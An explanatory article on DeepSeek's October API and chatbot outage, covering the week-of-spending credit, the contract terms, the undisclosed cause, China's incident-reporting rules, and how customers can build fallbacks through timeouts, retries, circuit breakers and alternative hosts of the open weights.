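After the October outage, DeepSeek paid its API customers more than its published terms required. It gave users of the free chatbot nothing, and it has not told either group what went wrong. Commentators have disagreed about whether the payment was enough and whether the company also owed its users an explanation.

### A week of spending returned

DeepSeek credited each account with the full amount that account had spent on the API from 8 to 14 October, the seven days before the outage. According to the notice that Wallstreetcn reproduced, DeepSeek would add the credit automatically and deduct later API charges from it before drawing on the customer's own balance.

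Some customers received the credit within five hours of the service's return. AI普瑞斯's *DeepSeek发放宕机补偿，有人拿到3000元* (2026) showed users' screenshots of it shortly before Wallstreetcn carried the notice at 17:54. The largest sum in those screenshots was 3,000 yuan, or about $450, while Liu's *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元* (2026) described light users who got a few tenths of a yuan. These are only the amounts that people chose to post, and big companies rarely publish their bills, so the largest credits were probably well above 3,000 yuan. One user said the credit had no expiry date, and the notice does not mention one.

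DeepSeek has not published the total cost of the credits. It later reported 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster. At its prices for new and cached text, that traffic would bring in roughly 7.4 million yuan a day, or 51 million a week, before any charge for the text the model writes. The credits may have cost much less, because the free chatbot accounts for an unknown part of the traffic.

The notice offered no compensation to chatbot users or to API customers who had spent nothing that week. People who use DeepSeek's models through another company's product had no direct claim either, because the credit went to the account that paid DeepSeek. In the notice, DeepSeek did not ask those companies to pass the credit on.

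The table compares the credit with what a customer would normally have spent during the outage. In each case the customer spends 240 yuan on every day of use.

| Pattern of use | Normal spending, 8:11 to 13:04 | Credit received | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spending, day and night | 49 yuan | 1,680 yuan | 34 to 1 |
| Even use, with tokens costing double in peak hours | 61 yuan | 1,680 yuan | 28 to 1 |
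| Even spending from 8:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday only | 117 yuan | 1,200 yuan | 10 to 1 |

Even the office customer in the last row received a credit worth ten times what it usually spent in those hours. It probably didn't spend most of the 117 yuan either, since DeepSeek charges by the token and a request that never ran used none. The credit was therefore mostly compensation for the trouble caused, with a small part refunding work that DeepSeek had charged for but failed to finish.

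### Losses that the credit ignored

Yicai Global called the offer "full compensation", which is misleading. DeepSeek refunded a week's bill in full, but a customer's losses may have little to do with its bill.

Interrupted work is one example. Tian Feng, the research institute head, told The Paper that losses grow with the length of a task. An AI agent that stops halfway may lose its record of what it was doing, leave files half edited and have to start again. If an agent had been rewriting a company's software since 4:00 and lost its place at 8:11, the company would have paid for four hours of tokens that it might have to buy again, and its staff would have spent the morning waiting. DeepSeek's calculation left out those tokens because it stopped at the end of 14 October, although the week's credit would usually cover them for a regular customer.

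A company's lost sales can be much larger. OpenCSG, an open-source AI community quoted by The Paper, pointed out that a company's systems may keep running while part of its work is stalled until another company recovers. The cost depends on how much of the business relies on the model.

Suppose a company's sales are spread evenly around the clock and the outage stops all of them. It would lose about a fifth of a day's sales and receive seven days of its API bill. The two amounts are equal if the API bill is about 2.9% of sales. A company with daily sales of 24,000 yuan and a daily API bill of 240 yuan, or 1% of sales, would lose about 4,900 yuan in sales and receive 1,680 yuan. The shortfall would be smaller in practice, because some buyers would come back in the afternoon and lost sales overstate lost profit. But DeepSeek's low prices make it likely that the API bill is a small share of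 sales, and a week's bill covers less of the loss when that share is small.

The credit was also worth less to a customer who wanted to leave, since it could be spent only on DeepSeek's API.

### Generous, routine or beside the point

Many users were pleased. Liu quoted one who thought DeepSeek had shown real sincerity by giving back a week's spending for five hours of failure. Others called the credit a "Liang-style quota reset", after the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, likening it to the way AI companies often restore customers' used-up allowances after a fault.

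The AI cloud executive who spoke to The Paper was less impressed, saying that cloud companies routinely compensate customers after a failure and that resets and credits are especially common among model companies.

Both can be right, because a routine kind of payment can still be unusually large. Cloud contracts commonly give customers back 10% of the month's bill if availability falls between 99% and 99.9%. The outage alone would have put October's availability at about 99.3%. On those terms, a customer spending 240 yuan a day would have received 744 yuan, less than half of what DeepSeek gave.

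Other commentators were more concerned with trust. Tian said that open weights gave DeepSeek a technical backup, but that it had nothing to fall back on if it lost users' trust, and that half of being reliable is explaining what went wrong. Minghui Liwang, an associate professor at Tongji University, told China Newsweek that people used to ask how hard a question a model could answer and now care more about whether it works consistently. Liwang thought Chinese AI companies most needed to build a complete service that people can trust.

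Most API customers have a weak complaint about money. Companies that lost far more than a week's API bill have a stronger one, but hardly any supplier of a cheap online service covers its customers' lost business. The criticism about trust is harder to answer, because a credit is no evidence that the service is safer than before.

### What the contract promised

DeepSeek does not promise any level of availability in its English-language API terms. It has published two versions, the first dated 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). The second, *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (DeepSeek, 2026), took effect on 29 April 2026 and shortens the company's name to "DSeek". Customers in China may have accepted Chinese terms with different wording, and large customers may have negotiated their own.

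The two versions agree on the main points. DeepSeek supplies the API "as is" and "as available", and does not guarantee that it will run without interruption or that anyone will fix its defects. Neither side has to pay for the other's indirect losses, such as lost profits. DeepSeek also caps its liability at what the customer spent over the previous 12 months, which is 87,600 yuan for a customer spending 240 yuan a day. The cap would rarely matter after an outage like this one, because most of the loss would be indirect and so already excluded.

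The terms did not entitle anyone to the October credit either. DeepSeek will consider refunding an unspent balance on request, but it does not refund money already spent. DeepSeek also expects developers to protect the availability of their own systems, including by monitoring them and preparing for emergencies.

The 2026 version adds that DeepSeek is not liable for interruptions due to power cuts, network failures, hacking or other causes "beyond our reasonable control". This exclusion would cover an attack and might cover a fault at a cloud partner. It would not cover a faulty update by DeepSeek's own engineers, though the other limits would still protect the company. A customer bringing a claim would therefore need to know the cause of the outage, which DeepSeek has not disclosed.

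DeepSeek comes closest to promising reliability in its general terms of use, which cover both the chatbot and the API. DeepSeek (2026) undertakes to protect the "stable operation" of its services with measures "not less than industry practices". A customer could argue that a well-run service would not have a component whose failure stops everything. But the same document offers the service "as is", and the API terms take priority where the two conflict.

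Chatbot users have slightly better protection on paper. DeepSeek's general terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid over 12 months, and leave consumers' legal rights intact. A free user could claim up to $100, but would have to prove a loss for which DeepSeek was legally responsible. The general terms also allow claims for indirect losses caused by deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. The API terms have no such exception, but Chinese law governs them, and China's Civil Code voids clauses that excuse a company from liability for property damage it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek caused the October outage in either way.

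Some competitors offer guarantees. UCloud, a Chinese cloud company that gives customers access to various models through one platform, has a *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* that sets availability measures and a compensation plan, calculated by calendar month. For work that cannot tolerate slowdowns, UCloud recommends paying in advance for reserved capacity. Customers with an SLA know beforehand what they will receive after an outage. DeepSeek's customers had to wait to find out, though in October they may well have done better than they would have under a formal guarantee.

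### Whether DeepSeek should have explained the cause

In the notice, DeepSeek promised to "resolutely" prevent the same kind of problem from happening again, but customers don't know what kind of problem it was. When chat and both model APIs failed together again in November, nobody outside the company could tell whether DeepSeek had broken its promise or suffered an unrelated fault. DeepSeek also set no deadline for removing its single-point dependencies, and by early December it had not announced that the work was finished.

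An explanation could help customers plan. If V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash depend on the same scheduler, for example, a customer gains little by keeping one as a backup for the other. If V4 Pro failed only because traffic from V4.1 Flash overwhelmed it, keeping both might still help. An explanation would also have left less room for rumours about a new model and for the chatbot's unfounded account of the outage.

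In early 2025, DeepSeek blamed attackers when it restricted new registrations, and a server shortage when it suspended API top-ups. Either restriction would have baffled users without an explanation. But DeepSeek gave no cause for its long chatbot outage in March 2026, and Tech Newsday's *DeepSeek suffers 7-hour disruption as startup prepares next-gen AI model* (2026) described this as the company's standard approach to reporting incidents. Its silence in October was therefore normal for the company.

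American AI companies explain some failures in detail and leave others unexplained. OpenAI published a full technical account of its December 2024 outage within days, but gave no cause for a shorter login failure in June 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic published a detailed report on three bugs that had worsened its Claude models' answers for several weeks, and said it did not usually share so much about its infrastructure. Customers of these companies can't count on an explanation either, but they have more reason to expect one for a failure as large as DeepSeek's.

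DeepSeek may have stayed silent for security reasons. If a single component can stop the whole service, naming it before engineers have built a substitute would show attackers what to target. DeepSeek may also want to protect commercial secrets, since a full account of the outage might have described one of the parts it withheld from its October code release. If a supplier was involved, a contract might also prevent DeepSeek from discussing it.

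However, DeepSeek could have said a good deal without these risks. It could have said whether the outage began with a faulty update, a broken machine, too much traffic or an outside supplier, and when its engineers fixed the original fault. None of that would help an attacker much. The argument for secrecy also looks weaker because DeepSeek published its traffic and its revenue per processor card just five days after the outage.

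An unfinished investigation is a good reason to wait a while before publishing. Engineers had located the cause by 9:06 that morning, but tracing how a fault spread can take much longer, and a company that publishes too early may have to correct itself. By early December, though, seven weeks had passed, and DeepSeek could at least have said that it was still investigating.

### China's incident-reporting rules

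Chinese law may have required DeepSeek to explain the outage to the government. Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. According to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, they cover attacks and also software or hardware failures that harm a system and adversely affect the country, society or the economy.

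The rules sort incidents into four grades, and companies must report all but the lowest. Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) explains that ordinary operators have four hours to report to their provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. If the outage was serious enough to require a report and DeepSeek noticed it at 8:11, its deadline was 12:11, when the service was still down.

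It is unclear whether the outage was serious enough to require a report, and law firms describe the test differently. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) gives the example of an incident that disrupts the daily lives and work of more than 100,000 people. DeepSeek has about 129 million monthly users, so an outage on a weekday morning almost certainly passed that number. But Zhong Lun's fuller description applies the threshold to water, power, transport, medical care, shopping and "other essential services". DeepSeek could argue that a chatbot is not essential, although that gets harder as more companies depend on its API.

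A direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan is also enough. If paid API use made up a tenth of the traffic in the earlier estimate, the credits alone would have cost slightly more than that. A regulator might not count voluntary credits as a direct loss, but it could count some of the customers' losses.

Stricter standards apply to "critical information infrastructure", the systems that the state considers most important. According to DLA Piper, operators must report a complete outage of such a system once it lasts ten minutes, and they have one hour to do so. Nothing public indicates that DeepSeek's service has this status.

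A report under the rules must include a preliminary analysis of the cause. A company that cannot provide one in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, according to CBL Translations' English version of the rules, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must submit a full account of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has changed. DeepSeek's would have been due by about 14 November.

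All of this goes to the authorities, and the rules do not require a company to tell its customers or the public anything. The regulator may therefore already have a detailed, unpublished explanation. Neither DeepSeek nor the regulator has said whether the company filed a report.

### The planned share listing

DeepSeek's plan to go public could eventually lead to more disclosure. The company has hired CITIC Securities to sponsor its application to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. China Newsweek reported that DeepSeek could apply as early as the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

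These investors may have received a private explanation of the outage, since anyone investing a large sum can ask for one before signing. DeepSeek had no publicly traded shares in October, so it had no duty to give the public the same information.

That will change if the listing goes ahead. Applicants must describe the important risks to their business in a prospectus, and listed companies must promptly announce major events that could move their share price. A five-hour outage would not always qualify, but it would be more likely to if the company lost large customers because of it or if it revealed a weakness that was expensive to fix. Even then, investors might learn what the outage cost but not which component failed.

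Huang Lichong, the investment executive who had warned about DeepSeek's valuation, told China Newsweek that the real test of the company's reliability would come when it listed, not while it was raising money privately. The STAR Market's review process lends his view some support, because the exchange sends applicants written questions about their business and publishes them with the answers. It could ask DeepSeek what happened on 15 October and whether the single-point dependencies are gone.

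## What customers can do about the next outage

When a model API fails, every task that needs the model waits or fails. The Paper quoted a post in which the open-source AI community OpenCSG gave as examples products that generate text, internal systems that process data, and programming tools that analyse code. On the morning of 15 October, apps that used DeepSeek's API had failed requests and abnormal responses, according to Wallstreetcn.

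An outage at one company can affect customers of another. Deepgram sells software for building voice agents, which hold spoken conversations and often use another company's language model. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI's models began returning more errors than usual. In its incident notice, *Issues with downstream LLM provider in Voice Agent API* (2026), Deepgram advised customers to set up several model providers, including at least one other than OpenAI. Customers who had not already done so had to make the change during the incident.

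An outage disrupts an AI agent's work more than it disrupts a single answer, because the agent needs the model at every step. The model chooses a step, the agent's software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model with the record of everything so far. If the API fails, the agent can't continue and the work stays half done. Tian Feng told The Paper that an outage becomes more like a work stoppage as AI becomes more like an employee.

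Long tasks are also more likely to be interrupted. Suppose an API has twelve one-hour outages in 92 days, which gives almost exactly the 99.46% availability that DeepSeek reported for V4.1 Flash. A request that takes a few seconds has about a 0.5% chance of failing. A task that needs the API for eight hours has about a 5% chance, because any outage that begins during those hours will interrupt it.

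### Four ways to respond

The cheapest response is to accept the downtime. A lot of work can wait until the afternoon, and a fallback costs money and can fail too. Suppose a fallback costs 100,000 yuan a year to build, test and maintain, and cuts downtime from 47 hours a year to five. It pays for itself only if an hour of downtime costs the company more than about 2,400 yuan. Many small customers lose less than that, and DeepSeek's October credit was worth many times what most of them would have spent that morning.

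In *DeepSeek突发宕机*, a column that the business site Huxiu published during the outage, Sikai (2026) advised companies to connect to two or three models from different providers through a separate layer of software that switches between them automatically. Sikai also advised them to read what each contract promises about availability and compensation, and argued that a supplier's price rises and rule changes can hurt a dependent company as badly as its outages. On this view, a company can be independent without training its own model, as long as it can switch providers.

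Sikai called this basic engineering, but it is harder than that suggests. According to the same column, a change in a supplier's interface could force a company to redo months of work on its prompts, the instructions it gives the model. Switching to a different model can require much the same work.

Customers can keep using the same model but get it from a different company. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so cloud companies can run the model on their own machines. Customers' prompts should need little change, and a fault in DeepSeek's scheduler or account system would not affect the other host.

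A company can also run the weights itself. OpenCSG argued that companies should decide which tasks suit an outside service, which could run on a local machine and which justify a computing system of their own. Its best point is that local requests don't pass through a single outside access point that someone else has to repair. OpenCSG has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells software for running and managing models on a company's own machines.

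### Making software tolerate a failure

Whichever option a company chooses, its software needs time limits, because a program can't react to a failure while it is still waiting. DeepSeek's ten-minute cut-off is far too long for most uses. V4.1 Flash normally starts its answer within half a second, so a ten-second limit on the wait for the first token is ample. The pause between tokens needs a separate limit, since a long answer can reasonably take a minute or more.

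Short time limits also stop requests from piling up. A company that sends 20 requests a second and waits ten minutes for each would have 12,000 in progress, above the 2,500 that DeepSeek allows one account. With a ten-second limit, it would have 200.

A program can retry after a failure. It should wait longer each time, for example by picking a random delay of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds. If 10,000 programs fail together and each picks a random delay of up to 16 seconds, about 625 retry each second, which is much less likely to prolong an overload than all 10,000 retrying at once after a fixed delay. The five delays add up to 31 seconds at most, so retries help with brief faults but not with an outage of several hours.

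Some errors, such as those caused by a badly written request, are not worth retrying, but error codes can be misleading. During two outages in February 2026, OpenRouter told users "User not found" when the real problem was its own overloaded database. A program that treated this error as final would have stopped retrying. OpenRouter (2026) acknowledged that some customers had spent time checking their access keys for a fault that wasn't there.

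For longer failures, a program needs its own circuit breaker, which stops all calls to the service when too many have failed, for example half of the last 20. The program then immediately gets an error, or an answer from a substitute, instead of waiting ten seconds every time. The breaker lets one test call through every 30 seconds and allows ordinary calls again when a test succeeds. During an outage as long as DeepSeek's, a company with 20 requests a second would make about 580 test calls instead of 350,000 ordinary ones.

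An agent has to save its progress, or it will lose a half-finished task in an outage. Its software can regularly store the conversation, a copy of the files and a list of completed actions. If it does this every ten minutes, an agent that started at 4:00 and lost its model at 8:11 repeats at most ten minutes of work instead of more than four hours. The list of actions prevents harmful repetition, such as paying an invoice twice. The software should give each payment a unique number before sending it, so that after a restart it can check whether that payment went through.

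The program can then switch providers automatically. A layer of software keeps a list of providers, converts each request to the format the chosen provider expects, and moves to the next one when a circuit breaker opens. Companies can write this layer themselves or use a gateway service such as OpenRouter, which sends a request to another host when the first returns an error.

### The arithmetic of a second provider

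How much a second provider helps depends on how often both fail at once. Suppose two services each match V4.1 Flash's 99.46% availability, or 47.3 hours of downtime a year by China Newsweek's figure. If they fail independently, both would be down about 0.003% of the time (0.0054 × 0.0054), or about 15 minutes a year.

If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from faults that hit both at the same time, those faults leave customers without either service for 4.7 hours a year. The rest of the downtime overlaps by chance for about 12 minutes, which brings the total to about 4.9 hours.

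| Services, each at 99.46% | Time per year with none working |
|---|---|
| One | 47.3 hours |
| Two, independent | 15 minutes |
| Two, with a tenth of downtime shared | 4.9 hours |
| Three, independent | 5 seconds |
| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | 4.7 hours |

A third provider therefore adds very little unless it avoids the faults that the other two share.

If the fallback fails to take over in one outage out of ten, the customer loses about 4.7 hours a year, the same as with a shared fault. With 30 failures a year and one minute per switch, the customer also loses half an hour to switching, twice the 15 minutes lost in the ideal case.

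### Why providers fail together

Two providers may depend on the same supplier. If a cloud partner's gateway caused DeepSeek's outage, as an AI company employee suggested to China News Jingwei, another model company using that gateway could have failed at the same time. OpenCSG advised companies to find out where a model runs and which services each request passes through.

A gateway that connects customers to many providers can also fail, cutting them off from all of those providers at once. OpenRouter failed for 38 minutes on 17 February and for 35 minutes on 19 February, both times because an outside cache that it used to check access keys dropped its connections. The cache was empty when it came back, so every request needed a fresh lookup and the database could not keep up. Engineers blamed the first failure on an attack that was happening at the time, and found the real cause only when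 the cache failed again. The two outages lasted 73 minutes in total, almost five times the 15 minutes of downtime a year expected with two independent providers. OpenRouter has since added circuit breakers around the cache.

Different hosts also often run the same software. Many use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. According to vLLM's deployment guide for V4.1 Flash, versions from before 13 October for AMD processors fail the first time a request reuses saved text. Any host that installed one of these versions would have had the same fault, even if it had its own machines, staff and building.

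Customers can also cause a second failure by all moving to the same substitute. Suppose DeepSeek normally serves 1,000 requests a second, and a smaller host usually receives 70 and can serve 100. If 3% of DeepSeek's traffic moves there, the host is full. If 5% moves, it receives 120 requests a second, and its existing customers start to see failures too. Their software may then switch to the next host on the list and overload that one.

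OpenRouter's page for V4.1 Flash shows that in early December the busiest route carried 13.2% of the model's tokens on OpenRouter, while several others carried 0.5% or less. If the busiest route failed and its traffic spread across the others in proportion to their size, each would receive about 15% more. If all of it went to a route with a 0.5% share, that route's OpenRouter traffic would rise to about 27 times its previous level. A customer can reduce the risk by spreading requests over several hosts or by paying for reserved capacity, which costs money even when idle.

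### How other hosts of DeepSeek's models have fared

Other hosts should have been able to keep working on 15 October, because they had their own copies of the weights. No public evidence shows whether they did. Press reports that day covered DeepSeek's own service, and the uptime figures that gateways published in early December do not go back that far. A five-hour rush to other hosts would hardly show in OpenRouter's weekly totals.

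The best evidence that switching hosts can help comes from November. Opper, which sells access to models through its own gateway, monitors three outside hosts of V4.1 Flash. According to Opper's page for the model, those hosts were available 99.88% of the time on average in the 30 days to 30 November, with about 52 minutes of downtime each, and at least one was always working. DeepSeek's own API for the model failed on 3 and 7 November, so a customer who could switch among the three hosts would have had a working alternative both times.

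Opper has a reason to advertise this result, and it took its data from the hosts' own status pages, which may miss small faults. Thirty days is also too short to show how often all three fail together. But the result supports the main reason to use another host, which is that DeepSeek's failures do not usually spread to everyone who runs its models.

These hosts also fail. DigitalOcean's V4 Pro service had a fault for 2 hours 39 minutes on 4 July 2026, according to Pulsetic's *DigitalOcean Status · History · Incident #5145* (2026). Pingoru's *DeepSeek V4 Pro went down* (2026) recorded a brief failure of the same model at Together AI on 11 May. Uptime varies a lot between hosts. For the older V4 Flash, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423* listed uptimes from about 93% to 100% in August. For V4.1 Flash in early December, 26 of the 33 standard routes showed 100%, and the worst showed 98.42%.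 A cut-price "flex" route showed only 81.81%, so the cheapest option may be a poor choice for emergencies.

### Differences between hosts

Hosts of the same model may run different versions. DeepSeek reported that its 17 October update raised V4.1 Flash's score from 31.2 to 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks using typed computer commands. A host that still uses the September weights offers a noticeably weaker model under almost the same name.

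The same reasoning setting can also have a different effect on another host. Customers can choose how much V4.1 Flash reasons before it answers, on a scale up to 100. According to vLLM's guide, "high" means 75 on DeepSeek's API but 50 in the published software that other hosts can use. A customer who switches without noticing this gets less reasoning, and perhaps worse answers, with no error message. Sending a number instead of a word avoids the problem if the host accepts numbers.

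Tool use needs particular care. To have an agent run a program or open a file, V4.1 Flash writes a request in DeepSeek's own format, which the host's software has to convert into the format the agent accepts. If the conversion goes wrong, the agent stops even though the host is working normally.

Speed and cost also vary between hosts. On OpenRouter, output speeds ranged from 38 to 260 tokens a second across routes, so an answer of 2,000 tokens could take anywhere from eight seconds to almost a minute. The average price customers paid for input text varied about thirtyfold, mainly because the share of it already cached ranged from 31% to 96%. A new host has none of a customer's conversations cached, so the first request after a switch costs more. At $0.30 per million new tokens and $0.006 per million cached ones, a typical agent prompt of 98,000 tokens costs about $0.03 with nothing cached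 and $0.0014 with 97.2% cached.

Data rules may exclude many of the substitutes. Of Opper's 16 routes to V4.1 Flash, only four keep data in the European Union. Some hosts keep nothing, but BytePlus may keep prompts and answers for up to 180 days to check for abuse. It stores flagged content in Malaysia, where staff can look at samples. A gateway with no restrictions could send customers' personal data to a host that their contracts forbid, so a company has to approve each host in advance.

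For these reasons, testing is the main ongoing work of maintaining a fallback. A company can replay a few hundred past requests, including some that use tools, on each host and repeat the test whenever the model or the host's software changes. If 200 requests all succeed, the real failure rate could still be about 1.5%, so a small test catches only common problems. Sending 1% or 2% of normal traffic to the fallback every day is a better check, because it also reveals expired keys, unpaid bills and low request limits before an emergency.

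### The cost of running the model

V4.1 Flash is too large for an ordinary computer. Its files take up about 511 gigabytes, and vLLM's guide lists a minimum of 614 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processor cards has 1,128 gigabytes, but four cards are enough if the model's large lookup tables are stored in the server's ordinary memory.

If each card rents for $3 an hour, eight cost about $210,000 a year and four about $105,000. A customer that spends 240 yuan a day on DeepSeek's API pays about $13,000 a year, so even the four-card server would cost eight times as much. The customer would also need people to maintain the server, and a second one if it did not want to depend on a single machine.

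Renting the machines only after an outage begins is cheaper but slow. The first load takes a long time according to the guide, which allows an hour for it. Customers also need time to find free machines, which may be scarce if others are trying to rent them too.

A smaller model such as V4 Flash can be a reasonable compromise. It is less capable than V4.1 Flash, but it could answer routine questions while harder work waits. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash MTP*, so its weights need at least 142 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. A sample command from DeepSeek runs the July version on four cards.

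### Which option suits which customer

Individual developers and companies whose work can wait half a day can reasonably accept the downtime. They still need to set time limits on requests, space out retries and save their progress, which takes little effort and prevents most of the avoidable damage.

A company whose own customers notice an outage within minutes should already have tested and approved at least one other host of the same DeepSeek model. This is the best choice for most businesses that rely on the API, because it covers failures like the one on 15 October without the work of adapting to a different model. Keeping V4 Pro at DeepSeek as a backup for V4.1 Flash would not have been enough, because both failed that morning.

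Adding a model from another developer is worth the extra work if an outage would be very expensive, or if the company also wants protection from price rises and withdrawn models. The company should check that the two providers don't share a cloud or a gateway, because a failure there could take both offline.

Running the model in-house suits companies that use it heavily and steadily enough to keep the machines busy, and companies whose data must not leave their premises. Protection from outages alone rarely justifies the cost. A company that runs its own server may still want an outside host as a backup, at least for work that isn't confidential.

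### Users of the chat app

Open weights did not directly help people who found DeepSeek's chatbot down on 15 October. The app and website send every message to DeepSeek's service, and users can't redirect them to another host. The model is also more than 500 gigabytes, which is too large for a phone or laptop.

If another company offers a chatbot that runs the same model, users can switch to it during an outage, but they won't be able to reach their earlier DeepSeek conversations until the service returns. The most useful precaution is to keep copies of important drafts and code outside DeepSeek.
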